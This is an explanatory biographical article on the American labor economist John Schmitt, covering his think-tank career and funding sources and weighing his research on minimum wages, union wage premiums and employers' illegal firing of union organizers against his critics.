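# John Schmitt, labor economist: career and research on wages, unions and technology

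## Who is John Schmitt, and where has he worked?

John Schmitt is an American labor economist who studies jobs, pay and the rules that govern both. He is a senior research fellow at the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington, which is separate from Europe's Centre for Economic Policy Research, also known as CEPR. He has spent most of his career at CEPR in Washington and two other organizations there, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. His best-documented research covers the minimum wage, unions, and the claim that new technology caused the rise in wage inequality.

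Schmitt usually explains pay by starting with labor-market institutions, the laws and organizations that shape wages and employment, such as minimum wages, unions and job protection. He thinks these largely determine who earns how much, and that governments can change them. Many economists would start instead with the supply of skills and employers' demand for them. Schmitt adopted his view early in his career. His entry in RePEc, a public index of economics research, lists a 1996 article called "Education isn't everything", and reports from 2009 and 2011 called "Inequality as Policy" and "Politics Matter".

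### Career

Schmitt earned an A.B. in public and international affairs at Princeton, then an M.Sc. and a Ph.D. in economics at the London School of Economics. RePEc dates the doctorate to 1993. His first papers were about Britain. In one, he traced changes in men's earnings between 1974 and 1988, and in others, he and Jonathan Wadsworth studied whether unemployment benefits affect how people search for work. He spent part of the early 1990s in El Salvador, first as a Fulbright scholar at the University of Central America in San Salvador and then for a year as an information officer with the United Nations peacekeeping mission.

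Schmitt worked at the Economic Policy Institute from 1995 to 2001. From 2005 to 2015 he was a senior economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, where he wrote his 2013 report on the minimum wage and most of his studies of unions.

Schmitt's employer between 2001 and 2005 is unclear, because neither EPI nor CEPR names one in its biography of him. RePEc lists papers he published in that period on home computers with Wadsworth, on European unemployment with three other economists, and on household spending for a labor institute in Amsterdam. He was also a regular visiting professor at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona from 1999 to 2015, and has consulted for the International Labor Organization, the European Commission and others. An undated biography, Carnegie Council's *John Schmitt*, gives his title at CEPR as "senior research associate", which does not appear in the other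 accounts. He may have had a looser tie to CEPR before he joined its staff, but that is a guess.

The sources also don't give a start date for his job as research director at Equitable Growth. He left CEPR in 2015 and, according to INET's *John Schmitt*, became EPI's vice president on January 1, 2018, so the Equitable Growth job falls between those dates. He was vice president until October 2021. For the period after that, Equitable Growth's *John Schmitt* lists him as senior economist and senior adviser at EPI, while EPI's own page lists him as a distinguished fellow. By January 2025 he was back at CEPR under his present title, which appears in that month's CEPR press release, *Despite Affordable Care Act Gains, Millions of Workers Still Lack Health Insurance*. EPI still lists him on its site, so the two posts may overlap.

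### The three organizations and their money

Critics of Schmitt's work often start with who pays for it, and the organizations' own disclosures answer a good part of that.

EPI studies the economy from the standpoint of working people. It calls itself nonpartisan but pairs its research with "effective outreach and advocacy efforts". Annenberg Classroom's *Economic Policy Institute*, a civics-education page, points out that EPI's board includes presidents of large unions that regularly back Democrats. By EPI's figures, unions supplied about 27 percent of its funding from 2010 through 2014 and foundations about 57 percent. In 2024 the union share was 12 percent and the foundation share 78 percent. InfluenceWatch's *Economic Policy Institute*, from a conservative project that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, reports that unions gave EPI more than $1.6 million in fiscal 2015, with the biggest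 teachers', public-sector and service unions each giving at least $100,000.

CEPR is the most openly combative of the three. The Hewlett Foundation, one of its funders, says in *Center for Economic and Policy Research* that CEPR was founded in 1999, and credits it with identifying problems "emerging from the neoliberal status quo". CEPR's *Funders* page lists mostly foundations, including Ford, Open Society, Russell Sage and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. It also lists two unions, the Communications Workers of America and the National Education Association, but gives no amounts. On an older page, CEPR put the foundation share of its funding at about 80 percent and named more unions, including the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

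Equitable Growth works differently, because it gives grants to university researchers as well as employing its own staff. Heather Boushey, an economist who had written with Schmitt at CEPR, founded it with John Podesta, a former chief of staff to President Clinton. Equitable Growth's *Statement on the passing of our founding funder, Herb Sandler* (2019) names the Sandler Foundation as its only funder at the start. By 2019 a dozen foundations supported it, and Sandler's share was falling to about a third. InfluenceWatch stresses its Democratic connections, noting that Podesta had also chaired the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, and that Boushey later served in the Biden administration.

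All three are left of center, and two of them take money from unions while publishing research on how unions affect pay. It is fair to keep this in mind when reading Schmitt, but it doesn't show whether a given number is wrong. Most of his numbers come from government surveys that an economist who disagrees with him can download and reanalyze. Funding can more easily influence which questions a think tank studies and how much it publicizes the answers.

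### Reports, briefs and journal articles

University economists write mainly for journals, while think-tank economists write for legislators, agency staff and reporters who have votes or deadlines coming up. Journal papers go through anonymous referees, who can demand changes or block publication, and the process often takes years. Think-tank economists usually produce reports, short briefs, testimony and formal comments on proposed regulations. Schmitt's list at EPI includes comments to the Federal Trade Commission on noncompete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a rival firm, and to the National Labor Relations Board on when two companies count as joint employers. It also includes a piece whose title urges readers to ignore new studies of the minimum wage in Minneapolis and Saint Paul.

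Reviewers also read this kind of work, but they have less power over it. EPI uses internal and external reviewers and lets authors decide whether and how to respond.

Several of Schmitt's reports later appeared in journals, sometimes in milder language. In a 2013 report, he asked why the minimum wage has "no discernible effect" on employment; in a 2015 article in *Industrial Relations*, he set out to explain "small employment effects". The change is clearer in his work on European unemployment. CEPR announced *Are Protective Labor Market Institutions Really at the Root of Unemployment?* (Howell, Baker and colleagues, 2006) as a report that "debunks the myth" that unions and unemployment benefits put Europeans out of work. In the journal version, *Are Protective Labor Market Institutions at the Root of Unemployment?*, Howell, Baker and colleagues (2007) wrote that the evidence "offers little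 support for this orthodox view", and they allowed an exception for benefits.

RePEc places Schmitt in the top 5 percent of its authors by number of works and by abstract views. The measures it lists for him do not include citation counts, which fits a career aimed more at policy readers than at other academics.

### The survey and the wage gaps

Nearly all of Schmitt's American research draws on the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Each month about a quarter of the households answer extra questions on hourly pay and union membership. A yearly supplement covers income and health insurance. The survey is large, public and decades old, so researchers can follow wages year by year from the 1970s.

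Schmitt has studied flaws in the Current Population Survey (CPS). In 2006 he and Dean Baker, a CEPR economist, published evidence that the CPS undercounts people without jobs. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) later hosted him and others for a session on how survey bias may understate unemployment, particularly among young Black men.

To measure inequality, economists rank all workers by wage and look at the wage at fixed points in the ranking. Ten percent of workers earn less than the 10th percentile wage, half earn less than the 50th percentile wage, or median, and 90 percent earn less than the 90th percentile wage. These three wages stand for low, middle and high pay, and comparing them gives two gaps.

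In an invented economy where wages at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are $12, $24 and $60 an hour, the 50/10 gap is 2 (24 divided by 12) and the 90/50 gap is 2.5 (60 divided by 24). If a higher minimum wage raises the bottom wage to $15, the 50/10 gap falls to 1.6 and the 90/50 gap stays the same. If instead the top wage rises to $72, the 90/50 gap rises to 3 and the 50/10 gap stays at 2. Because the gaps can change separately, and in different decades, a theory that explains one may not explain the other. Schmitt and his co-authors rely on this point in "Don't Blame the Robots", their paper on technology and wages.

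### Books and other research

During his first period at EPI, Schmitt co-wrote three editions of *The State of Working America* with Lawrence Mishel and Jared Bernstein, according to the World Economic Forum's *John Schmitt*. The book is EPI's statistical survey of pay, jobs and family incomes. Its main message in those years was that most workers' wages had stagnated or fallen since the 1970s, while the gap between their pay and pay at the top had widened.

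Schmitt and the French economist Jérôme Gautié edited *Low-Wage Work in the Wealthy World* (2010), for which a large team studied the same five industries (retail, hotels, hospitals, food processing and call centers) in the United States and five European countries. Researchers in this field usually count a job as low-wage if it pays less than two-thirds of the national median, the definition Schmitt used in his 2012 CEPR report, *Low-wage Lessons*. In the invented economy above, that line would be $16. About a quarter of American workers were below the line, compared with 8.5 percent in Denmark.

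Firms in all six countries faced global competition, so the contributors looked to national institutions to explain the differences between countries. Their strongest example was meat processing. Large retailers were pushing down prices everywhere, and plants in the United States and several European countries responded by hiring low-wage immigrant labor. In Denmark, strong unions prevented this, and firms invested more in automation and kept wages up. The same happened to a lesser extent in France, where the legal minimum wage is high. Other findings in the book fit this explanation less well. Hotel room cleaners did not fare much better under Europe's stronger labor-relations systems, and low-wage work had grown substantially in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands since the early 1990s as employers found ways around the rules.

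One objection is that Europe's better wages led to higher unemployment. The OECD, the organization of rich economies, took a similar view in the 1990s, when it blamed rigid labor markets for European joblessness. Schmitt and three co-authors, who admitted that they began as skeptics, tested this view in *Labor Market Institutions and Unemployment* (Glyn, Baker and colleagues, 2003). Average unemployment across 19 rich countries had risen from 2.1 percent in the early 1960s to 8.8 percent in the early 1990s. When they plotted unemployment in 1980–99 against each labor market institution in turn, they found little or no association. They also ran regressions, which estimate the effect of several factors at once, on 20 countries over 40 years. Institutions accounted for only a minor part of the differences in how unemployment had evolved, and their estimated effects changed markedly from one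 period to another.

Howell and colleagues acknowledged an important exception in 2007. Across studies, countries with more generous unemployment benefits did tend to have more unemployment. They doubted that the effect was large, and they also doubted its direction, since high unemployment may lead governments to raise benefits. The sample of twenty countries is also small. The unstable estimates weaken the confident case against European institutions, but those institutions may still have reduced employment.

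In *Ex-offenders and the Labor Market*, Schmitt and Kris Warner (2010) estimated the number of former prisoners of working age, because there was no direct public count. They took everyone released from state and federal prisons in each year from 1962 to 2008, then subtracted those who had probably died, turned 65 or gone back to prison. That left between 5.4 and 6.1 million people. A second method, using survey data on men's chances of ever going to prison, gave 5.5 million. Because only about 44 percent of people with felony convictions go to prison, they divided the number of former prisoners by 0.44 to estimate that 12 to 14 million people had a felony record.

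They combined that total with other researchers' estimates of how far a criminal record lowers a person's chance of having a job, and calculated that records reduced employment by 1.5 to 1.7 million workers in 2008 and lowered the male employment rate by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points. The head count looks reliable because two methods agree on it, but the estimate of job losses is less certain because it depends on separating the effect of prison from whatever else made these men hard to employ. Schmitt and Warner attributed the growth in numbers to longer and more frequent sentences, noting that crime was below its 1980 level. In the journal version, *Ex-Offenders and the Labor Market* (Schmitt and Warner, 2011), they more bluntly called the changes in criminal justice "draconian".

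Since returning to CEPR, Schmitt has worked mostly on health insurance with Emma Curchin. He had already written on the subject in 2012, when he forecast that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-insurance law, would cut the uninsured share of low-wage workers from close to 40 percent to below 20 if the states and the federal government fully implemented it (Common Dreams 2012). Some states refused to expand Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, but the share still fell to about 20 percent, so the forecast has held up well.

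Curchin and Schmitt (2025), in *A Complicated Maze*, found that employers' plans cover 70.7 percent of workers and Medicaid covers another 10.3 percent. One in ten workers has no insurance. Among workers with a union contract, 3.0 percent are uninsured, compared with 9.8 percent of other workers, though this comparison does not adjust for the different jobs the two groups hold. They also estimated that as many as 12.8 million workers could lose Medicaid if Congress withdrew funding for the program's expansion. Congress tightened the eligibility rules instead, so the estimate applies to a proposal that was not enacted.

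Their 2026 report, CEPR's *The High Cost of Living*, shifted the focus from health coverage to its cost, and Axios reported on it in *Working families spend nearly $4,000 annually on health care* (2026). The median working family spent $3,960 on premiums and other health costs in 2024, while a family at the 90th percentile spent $14,800. About one worker in eight belonged to a family that spent more than a tenth of its pre-tax income on health care. Among workers in the poorest fifth of families, more than one in five did.

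## What did he find about the minimum wage and jobs?

In his February 2013 State of the Union address, President Obama proposed raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $9 an hour. The next day, CEPR announced Schmitt's report "Why Does the Minimum Wage Have No Discernible Effect on Employment?" Schmitt reviewed the research since about 2000 and concluded that modest increases eliminate few or no jobs. He argued that employers, who normally buy less of something when its price goes up, don't cut more jobs because they have many other ways to cope and because a higher minimum adds little to most firms' total costs.

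In a CEPR press release, *New Paper Finds Modest Minimum Wage Increases Have Little Impact on Employment* (2013), Schmitt said that the idea of job losses from a $9 minimum was "just not supported by the evidence". His report described the alternatives to job cuts as "more than sufficient" to avoid losses. He was slightly more careful in the journal version, *Explaining the Small Employment Effects of the Minimum Wage* (2015), where he called them "sufficient".

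### What the studies found

Economists measure the minimum wage's effect on jobs with the employment elasticity, the percentage change in employment associated with a 1 percent rise in the minimum wage. If the elasticity is −0.1, a 10 percent rise is associated with a 1 percent fall in employment. Many studies look at teenagers because many of them earn the minimum wage or close to it.

As Schmitt recounts, a federal commission spent four years and $17 million studying the minimum wage around 1980. Three economists who had worked for the commission concluded that a 10 percent increase in the minimum most plausibly cut teenage employment by between zero and 1.5 percent (an elasticity between 0 and −0.15). In the early 1990s, other economists began comparing places that raised their minimum with similar places that did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey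 and Pennsylvania by phone before and after New Jersey's 1992 increase, and found no sign that New Jersey had lost jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher, the best-known critics of this research, said the survey was poorly designed. Card and Krueger replied with payroll records that confirmed their result.

Schmitt relied most on two reviews that pooled estimates from across the literature. Hristos Doucouliagos and T.D. Stanley gathered the estimates in 64 studies of American teenagers and gave more weight to the more precise ones, which clustered near zero. The less precise estimates leaned toward job losses instead of scattering evenly around that cluster. This is a sign of publication bias, meaning that researchers or journals had probably held back results that showed no effect. Paul Wolfson and Dale Belman then pooled 201 estimates from 27 later studies and also found no statistically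 significant loss of jobs.

Neumark and Wascher read the literature differently. Of the 33 studies they considered most credible, 28 pointed to job losses. In *Minimum Wages and Employment* (2006), they added that the losses were larger among the least-skilled workers, and called the evidence for this "relatively overwhelming". Schmitt answered that their selection was subjective. Only about half of the studies they reviewed used American data, and five of the 19 American studies they rated most credible were their own.

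That complaint is fair, but pooling also has a weakness. A study with a huge sample can produce a very precise estimate and still compare the wrong places. Weighting by precision doesn't fix that, so somebody has to judge which designs to trust. Neumark and Wascher made that judgment openly, though they were judging their own work along with everyone else's.

The proposed rise from $7.25 to $9 was about 24 percent. With an elasticity of −0.01, close to the pooled result, employers would cut about 2 of every 1,000 teenage jobs. They would cut 24 with an elasticity of −0.1, which is within the old commission economists' range, and 72 with an elasticity of −0.3. Even at −0.3, most teenagers would keep their jobs and many would get a raise, but the 72 who lost their jobs would lose all their pay from that work.

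Writing at Econlib in 2013, the economist David Henderson objected to people citing Schmitt's report as evidence that the effect was small. He argued that if nobody can discern an effect, nobody knows that it is small. He is right that the two claims differ, but a precise study that detects no effect still rules out large ones. The pooled estimates were precise enough to make −0.3 look unlikely for teenagers as a whole, but not to distinguish −0.01 from zero.

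### Why employers might keep the same number of workers

Schmitt compared three models of the labor market. In the competitive model, each worker earns what their work adds to the firm's revenue. If the law sets a wage above that amount, the firm loses money on the worker and has to cut the job or recover the money another way, such as by cutting hours or training.

In the institutional model, pay depends partly on custom and bargaining, and firms rarely run as efficiently as they could. A higher wage bill can push managers to fix problems they had tolerated.

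The monopsony model assumes that employers have power to set wages. Changing jobs is difficult and slow, so a firm that pays a little less than its rivals doesn't lose everyone at once, though it has vacancies and frequent departures. Suppose a restaurant has ten workers at $10 an hour and would have to offer $11 to attract one more. If it must then pay everyone $11, its wage bill rises from $100 an hour to $121, so the extra worker costs $21 and the owner leaves the job empty. With a legal minimum of $11, the restaurant has to pay the ten workers $11 anyway, so an eleventh costs only $11 and employment can rise. Once the minimum exceeds what an additional worker brings in, the model predicts the same job losses as the competitive model.

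### The eleven adjustments

Schmitt listed eleven things that can happen instead of layoffs. Employers can cut hours, benefits or training. They can hire more skilled people in place of less skilled ones, raise prices, run the business better, hold down pay for higher earners, or accept lower profits. Workers may work harder or stay in their jobs longer, and they may spend their raises at businesses that employ other low-wage workers.

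He thought the evidence was strongest for four of these. The most important was probably lower turnover. Employers of low-wage workers constantly recruit and train replacements, and people leave less often when the job pays better. Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich had compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders and found that turnover among teenagers and restaurant workers fell after a minimum wage increase.

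Schmitt drew on a study of fast-food restaurants in Georgia and Alabama during the federal increases of 2007 to 2009 for evidence that employers respond to a higher minimum wage with better organization and smaller raises. Barry Hirsch, Bruce Kaufman and Tetyana Zelenska interviewed the managers, who planned to ask for better attendance and faster work. Many also meant to delay or limit raises for their more experienced staff. This narrows the gap between the lowest-paid workers and those just above them, which economists call wage compression. A survey by Sara Lemos found that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised food prices by at most 4 percent and overall prices by at most 0.4 percent.

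A hypothetical restaurant shows how these adjustments can add up. It has $1 million in annual sales and 20 workers who each work 1,000 hours a year at $7.25 an hour. Raising their pay to $9 costs $35,000 a year. If five fewer people quit each year and each replacement costs $1,500, the restaurant saves $7,500. Skipping a 50-cent hourly raise for four full-time supervisors saves roughly another $4,000. The owner could cover the remaining $23,500 without firing anyone by raising prices about 2.4 percent, or 12 cents on a $5 burger, provided that customers keep coming.

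In the example, the supervisors and the customers pay most of the cost. In a reply to the newspaper columnist Charles Lane, CEPR (2013) agreed that the money comes "mostly out of other workers' pockets", and argued that the same is true of everyone's pay.

### Lost benefits and larger increases

Henderson's other, more serious objection was that if employers make up for the higher wage by cutting benefits, the effect on jobs will be small, but even the workers who keep their jobs may be worse off. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that opponents of the minimum wage often explain small job effects this way.

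Schmitt found little evidence that employers cut benefits to offset a higher minimum wage. A raise of $1.75 an hour comes to $3,640 over a full-time year, and an employer can offset all of it this way only if the worker's benefits are worth at least that much. Many low-wage workers had no health insurance, so they had little to lose. Employers can also cut hours or offer worse schedules, but researchers have much less data on those changes.

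In its reply to Lane, CEPR calculated whether low-wage workers as a group would still gain if the critics were right about jobs. Lane had cited Neumark and Wascher's estimate that a federal increase left 300,000 fewer young people in work. CEPR first calculated that affected workers would work 10 percent fewer hours over the year and take home 8 percent more pay. Lane then pointed out that the estimate covered only the last step of the increase, from $6.55 to $7.25. On the corrected figures, the workers would work 10 percent fewer hours and take home 2 percent less pay. CEPR said this still wasn't a "horror story", but it means the case for the increase depends on Neumark and Wascher being wrong about the size of the job losses.

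Schmitt's conclusion covers only modest increases. The $9 proposal was modest by historical standards, since the minimum had peaked in the late 1960s at $9.22 in 2012 dollars. Belman and Wolfson (2014), in *What Does the Minimum Wage Do?*, agreed with him about moderate increases but suspected that large ones could reduce employment. They had no American evidence to test this, because no large increases had happened yet. Neumark, in *The Employment Effects of Minimum Wages*, likewise called past research "quite uninformative" about the much higher minimums that states and cities were then adopting.

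### The dispute over job growth

Jonathan Meer and Jeremy West argued that most researchers had been looking for the wrong thing. In *Effects of the Minimum Wage on Employment Dynamics* (2016), they found that a higher minimum wage slows job growth over several years, especially for young workers and in low-wage industries. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary (2014), growth slowed because expanding businesses created fewer jobs, not because shrinking ones cut more.

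If a state that normally adds 20,000 jobs a year adds only 15,000 a year after raising its minimum wage, it is 5,000 jobs short after one year, which is easy to miss, and 20,000 short after four. Researchers often allow each state its own long-run trend so that they don't blame the minimum wage for a slowdown that was already under way. But Meer and West showed that such a trend can also hide a slowdown that the minimum wage caused. Their results agreed across three sets of employer records, which together cover 1975 to 2012 and nearly every job in the country.

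Dube had objected to an early draft of Meer and West's paper because it showed effects in manufacturing, where few people earn near the minimum, and none in retail or food service. Meer and West responded with results for each industry. In CEPR's *More on Meer and West's Minimum Wage Study* (2014), Schmitt plotted those results against each industry's average wage, and then against its share of workers earning $7 to $10 an hour. If the minimum wage were slowing job growth, the effects should have been largest in low-wage industries, but he found no relationship with either measure. In one of the data sets, the biggest losses were in management services, the best-paid industry, and were more than three times as large as those in hotels and restaurants.

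Meer and West had already noted that the management result didn't appear in their other industry data and that few firms were involved. Schmitt's plots also have only one point per industry, many of them imprecise, so a real pattern could be hard to see. Still, he suggested a good test, which was for Meer and West to run their method on wages as well as jobs. A minimum wage that doesn't raise pay in an industry can hardly be the reason hiring slowed there.

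### Seattle

Seattle raised its minimum wage for most workers from $9.47 to $11 in April 2015 and to $13 in January 2016, on the way to $15. A University of Washington team with access to state records of hours and pay estimated large losses in low- and moderate-wage work, which the Heritage Foundation's *A Guide to New Research on Seattle’s Minimum Wage* (2017) put at 10 percent of hours. By the team's estimates, each 1 percent rise in wages went with a 3 percent fall in employment, so low-wage workers as a group lost more than they gained. But Michael Reich, Sylvia Allegretto and Anna Godoey at Berkeley found no effect on food-service employment in *Seattle’s Minimum Wage Experience 2015-16* (2017).

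Ben Zipperer and Schmitt criticized the Washington study in the Economic Policy Institute's *The “high road” Seattle labor market*. Their main objection was that Seattle was booming. Over two years, the number of jobs paying under $19 an hour fell by 8.5 percent while the number paying more grew by 21.2 percent. A boom raises some workers' pay above $19, which looks like a loss of jobs if only those below that line are counted. The Washington team tried to allow for the boom by comparing Seattle with other parts of the state.

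Zipperer and Schmitt used the Washington team's restaurant estimates to show that the comparison had failed. The team found that the $13 minimum cut restaurant jobs paying under $19 an hour by 10.7 percent but left the total number of restaurant jobs unchanged, which agreed with the Berkeley team's finding on total restaurant jobs. Jobs under $19 made up about 65 percent of the total, so the better-paid 35 percent must have grown by about 20 percent to offset the loss. A $13 minimum is an implausible cause of that growth.

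The study also left out businesses with several locations, such as chains, which employed nearly 40 percent of the workforce. If workers moved from small restaurants to chains, the team would have counted their jobs as lost. The team pointed to a survey in which multi-site employers were more likely than others to report cutting staff. Zipperer and Schmitt replied that owners' reports are no substitute for job counts.

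Their criticism makes the 3-to-1 estimate very hard to accept, but it doesn't show that Seattle lost no work. They calculated from the team's data that low-wage work fell by 4.1 million hours a quarter and higher-wage work rose by 2.0 million. Even if all those extra hours were low-wage work whose pay had risen above $19, about half the estimated loss would remain.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

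Reviewers now often use the own-wage elasticity, which compares the change in jobs with the change in the affected group's average pay. At −1, job losses cancel the whole gain in pay. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, collected 88 studies and found a median of −0.13 among the 72 published in academic journals. At that median, job losses offset about 13 percent of the potential gain in earnings. By September 2025 their collection had grown to 97 studies. The −0.13 median supports the title Schmitt chose for the journal version of his paper, "small employment effects", better than the original "no discernible effect".

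Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) made the most detailed recent challenge in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*. They reworked an influential 2019 study by Doruk Cengiz, Dube, Attila Lindner and Zipperer, who had examined 138 state increases and found that almost as many jobs appeared just above each new minimum as disappeared below it. The 2019 study measured jobs per resident, which can hide job losses if the population also falls, and Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found that population tended to fall after increases. When they held population fixed, total employment fell by 0.6 percent with large states counting for more, and by 1.3 percent with all states counting equally, after increases in the minimum that averaged only about 10 percent.

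Schmitt's test from Seattle casts doubt on the larger of those figures. About 0.8 of the 1.3 points came from jobs paying at least $5 above the new minimum, where he would expect no effect. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez think business closures could explain this, but they also found no rise in average pay across the economy. Their restaurant results are more convincing, because restaurant pay did rise. Restaurant jobs fell in every version, including the one using jobs per resident, with average elasticities between −0.09 and −0.19. Those losses cancel more than half of the gain in pay in every version, and all of it in some.

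Much larger minimum-wage increases have happened since Schmitt wrote. Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* (June 2026) compares the 30 states that have raised their minimums since 2013 with the 20 that stayed at $7.25. The average minimum in the first group reached $14.44 in 2025. By 2023–25, restaurant pay had risen 7.7 percent more in those states than in the others, and restaurant jobs per resident had risen 0.3 percent more, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. States with the highest minimums showed no sign of larger job losses.

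This is the best evidence so far that Schmitt's conclusion holds beyond modest increases, but the test was milder than the near doubling of minimums suggests. Pay rose only about 8 percent more than elsewhere, presumably because restaurants in the $7.25 states were raising pay too. The margin of error also allows for job losses of up to 3 percent, which would cancel about two-fifths of the gain in pay. When Dube compared neighboring counties across state lines, the pay gain was only 4.2 percent, and the margin of error allowed for job losses of up to 3.7 percent, enough to cancel most of that gain.

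Dube also counted jobs per resident and gave large states more weight, the two choices that Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez dispute. Counting per resident can be justified because people may leave a state over its housing costs, which would reduce the number of restaurant jobs there. Dube acknowledges that his data do not cover hours, so his comparison would miss cuts to shifts at restaurants that kept their staff.

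## What did he find about unions, pay and illegal firings?

Schmitt found that unions raise wages most for low-paid workers. He also estimated that employers keep unions out by illegally firing a large share of the people who organize them. His pay estimates use standard methods and broadly agree with other research. His firing estimates depend on several assumptions, which lawyers for employers attacked within months.

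### The union wage premium

The union wage premium is how much more unionized workers earn than similar workers without a union. Most economists had estimated it for the average worker, usually at 10 to 20 percent. Schmitt (2008), in *The Union Wage Advantage for Low-Wage Workers*, estimated it separately at nine pay levels, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

Schmitt used Current Population Survey records from 2003 to 2007 on about 861,000 workers, and counted workers as unionized if they belonged to a union or had one representing them at work. Union jobs are more common in some industries and states than in others, so he controlled for industry and state, as well as age, sex, race and education, to separate the effect of the union from theirs. He used quantile regression, which estimates the union wage premium separately at each pay level, while ordinary regression estimates it only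 at the average wage.

The union wage premium was 20.6 percent at the 10th percentile, 13.7 percent at the 50th and 6.1 percent at the 90th, falling at every step in between. An ordinary regression on the same data gave 11.9 percent. Most states showed a similar pattern, though in a few, including Maine and Colorado, the estimate for the highest earners was negative.

A larger premium at the bottom narrows pay gaps among union workers. In the earlier example, wages at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are $12, $24 and $60. If everyone joined a union and received these premiums, they would rise to about $14.47, $27.29 and $63.66. The 50/10 gap would fall from 2 to 1.89, and the 90/50 gap from 2.5 to 2.33. When only some workers are in a union, the effect on overall inequality is less certain, because a raise for a union member in the middle widens the gap with a nonunion worker at the bottom.

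This kind of regression ranks workers against others with the same measured characteristics. A worker at the 10th percentile therefore earns little for someone of that age, education and industry, and could be a cashier or a badly paid engineer. Schmitt called the 20.6 percent the gain for "the typical low-wage worker", which goes somewhat further than the method allows.

The method also can't rule out that unionized workers differ in ways the survey doesn't record. Union jobs pay more, so they attract more applicants, and employers can pick the most skilled or reliable. The estimated union raise then includes pay that these people might have earned anyway. If employers are choosiest when filling low-paid jobs, where the union raise is largest, this would also exaggerate the difference between the raises for low-paid and high-paid workers. Schmitt did not discuss the problem in the paper.

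He did discuss an error that lowers the estimated union premium. About 30 percent of the wages in the survey are missing, and the Census Bureau fills each gap with the wage of a similar person, who may not be in a union, so union and nonunion pay look more alike than they are. When Schmitt dropped the records with filled-in wages, the average premium rose from 11.9 to 15.7 percent. He kept them in his main results so that the smaller states would have enough workers to analyze.

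Jones and Schmitt (2014), in *Union Advantage for Black Workers*, found that unionized Black workers earned 27 percent more than nonunion Black workers, or 15.6 percent more after similar adjustments. The adjustments explained about two-fifths of the raw gap. The premium was 19.7 percent in low-wage occupations such as cashier and janitor. It was also much larger for workers without a four-year degree than for those with one. These results support the 2008 pattern without relying on percentiles.

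### How often employers fire union supporters

American workers usually form a union by winning a secret-ballot election run by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that also handles complaints under the main labor law. Firing someone for supporting a union is illegal, but the employer owes only the worker's lost wages, minus whatever the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime. The average award in 1990 was $2,749. An employer can therefore fire a campaign's leader and frighten the other workers before the vote at little cost.

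Schmitt and Zipperer (2007), in *Dropping the Ax*, estimated how often this happens, and Schmitt and Zipperer (2009) extended the estimates to 2007 in an update with the same title. The NLRB doesn't publish the number of workers fired during election campaigns, so they adapted a method from earlier researchers. Paul Weiler, a Harvard law professor, had calculated that employers illegally fired one union supporter in 20 in 1980. Robert LaLonde and Bernard Meltzer of the University of Chicago objected that many of those firings had nothing to do with election campaigns, and lowered the figure to one in 63. Schmitt and Zipperer used LaLonde and Meltzer's version:

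**Firing rate = (reinstatement cases × 0.51 × 2.2) ÷ pro-union votes**

In 2000, the NLRB closed 1,224 reinstatement cases, meaning cases that ended with the employer offering fired workers their jobs back. LaLonde and Meltzer had found that 51 percent of such cases came from organizing campaigns, which gives 624 cases. A government review had found an average of 2.2 workers per case, which gives about 1,373 fired workers. That year 100,815 people voted for a union, so the firing rate was 1.4 percent, or one union supporter in 73.

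By this method, the rate rose from about 0.1 percent in the early 1950s to 2.7 percent in the early 1980s, fell to 1.2 percent in the late 1990s, and averaged 1.9 percent from 2001 to 2007. The last increase came more from a fall in pro-union votes than from a rise in firings. Between the late 1990s and 2001–07, estimated firings rose from 1,092 to 1,291 a year, while votes for a union fell from 93,365 to 67,339. In 2007 firings were down to 1,032, but the rate reached 2.3 percent because only 44,503 people voted for a union.

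Votes fell partly because unions were avoiding elections. In a "card check" campaign, a union collects signatures from a majority of workers and presses the employer to recognize it without a vote. Schmitt and Zipperer adjusted for this by raising the number of union supporters by 30 percent, which lowered the 2007 rate to 1.8 percent. They called the adjustment conservative because it adds supporters but no firings. It is also very rough, because it depends on estimates of the share of new private-sector union members who joined through elections, which ranged from 31 percent to an impossible 133 percent for individual years.

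The report's best-known figure, that employers fire about one in five union activists, depends on two more assumptions, that employers fire only activists and that activists make up 10 percent of union supporters. Together these raise the rate tenfold, from 2.3 percent to 23 percent. After the card-check adjustment, the result is 18 percent, which Schmitt and Zipperer described as "more than one-in-seven". They had no measurement of how many supporters are activists. For 2001–07, their estimate was 19 percent if activists were a tenth of supporters, about 38 percent if they were a twentieth, and between 9 and 10 percent if they were a fifth.

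### The employers' lawyers respond

In 2007, Congress was considering the Employee Free Choice Act, which would have let unions win recognition through card check even if the employer objected. Supporters of the bill were quoting the one-in-five figure. Christlieb and King (2007) argued in *The Perils of Union Activism Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* that the figure had "no basis in fact". Both worked for Littler Mendelson, a large law firm that represents only employers.

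They caught a mistake in the 2007 edition. Schmitt and Zipperer wrote that they counted "only those cases where the NLRB issued an order for reinstatement", and that leaving out settlements probably made their estimate too low, but they had included the settlements. Of the 1,042 reinstatement cases in 2005, employers had settled 912 before anyone ruled on them, and the NLRB, its judges or the federal courts had decided the other 130. Schmitt and Zipperer corrected the description in 2009 and kept the method.

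They counted settlements because the NLRB strongly encourages both sides to settle before a formal ruling, so counting only rulings would miss most illegal firings. They acknowledged that some employers settle even though they broke no law. Christlieb and King explained that these employers do so because a settlement can cost less than a hearing and appeals, and usually states that the employer admits nothing. Still, the employers who settled agreed to offer the workers their jobs back. That is a lot to concede to someone fired for a good reason, so leaving out all 912 cases surely goes too far.

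The estimate could also be too low because some fired workers never complain, as they would gain little from it. But it could be too high because the count of firings includes campaigns that unions abandoned before a vote, while the count of supporters includes only people who voted.

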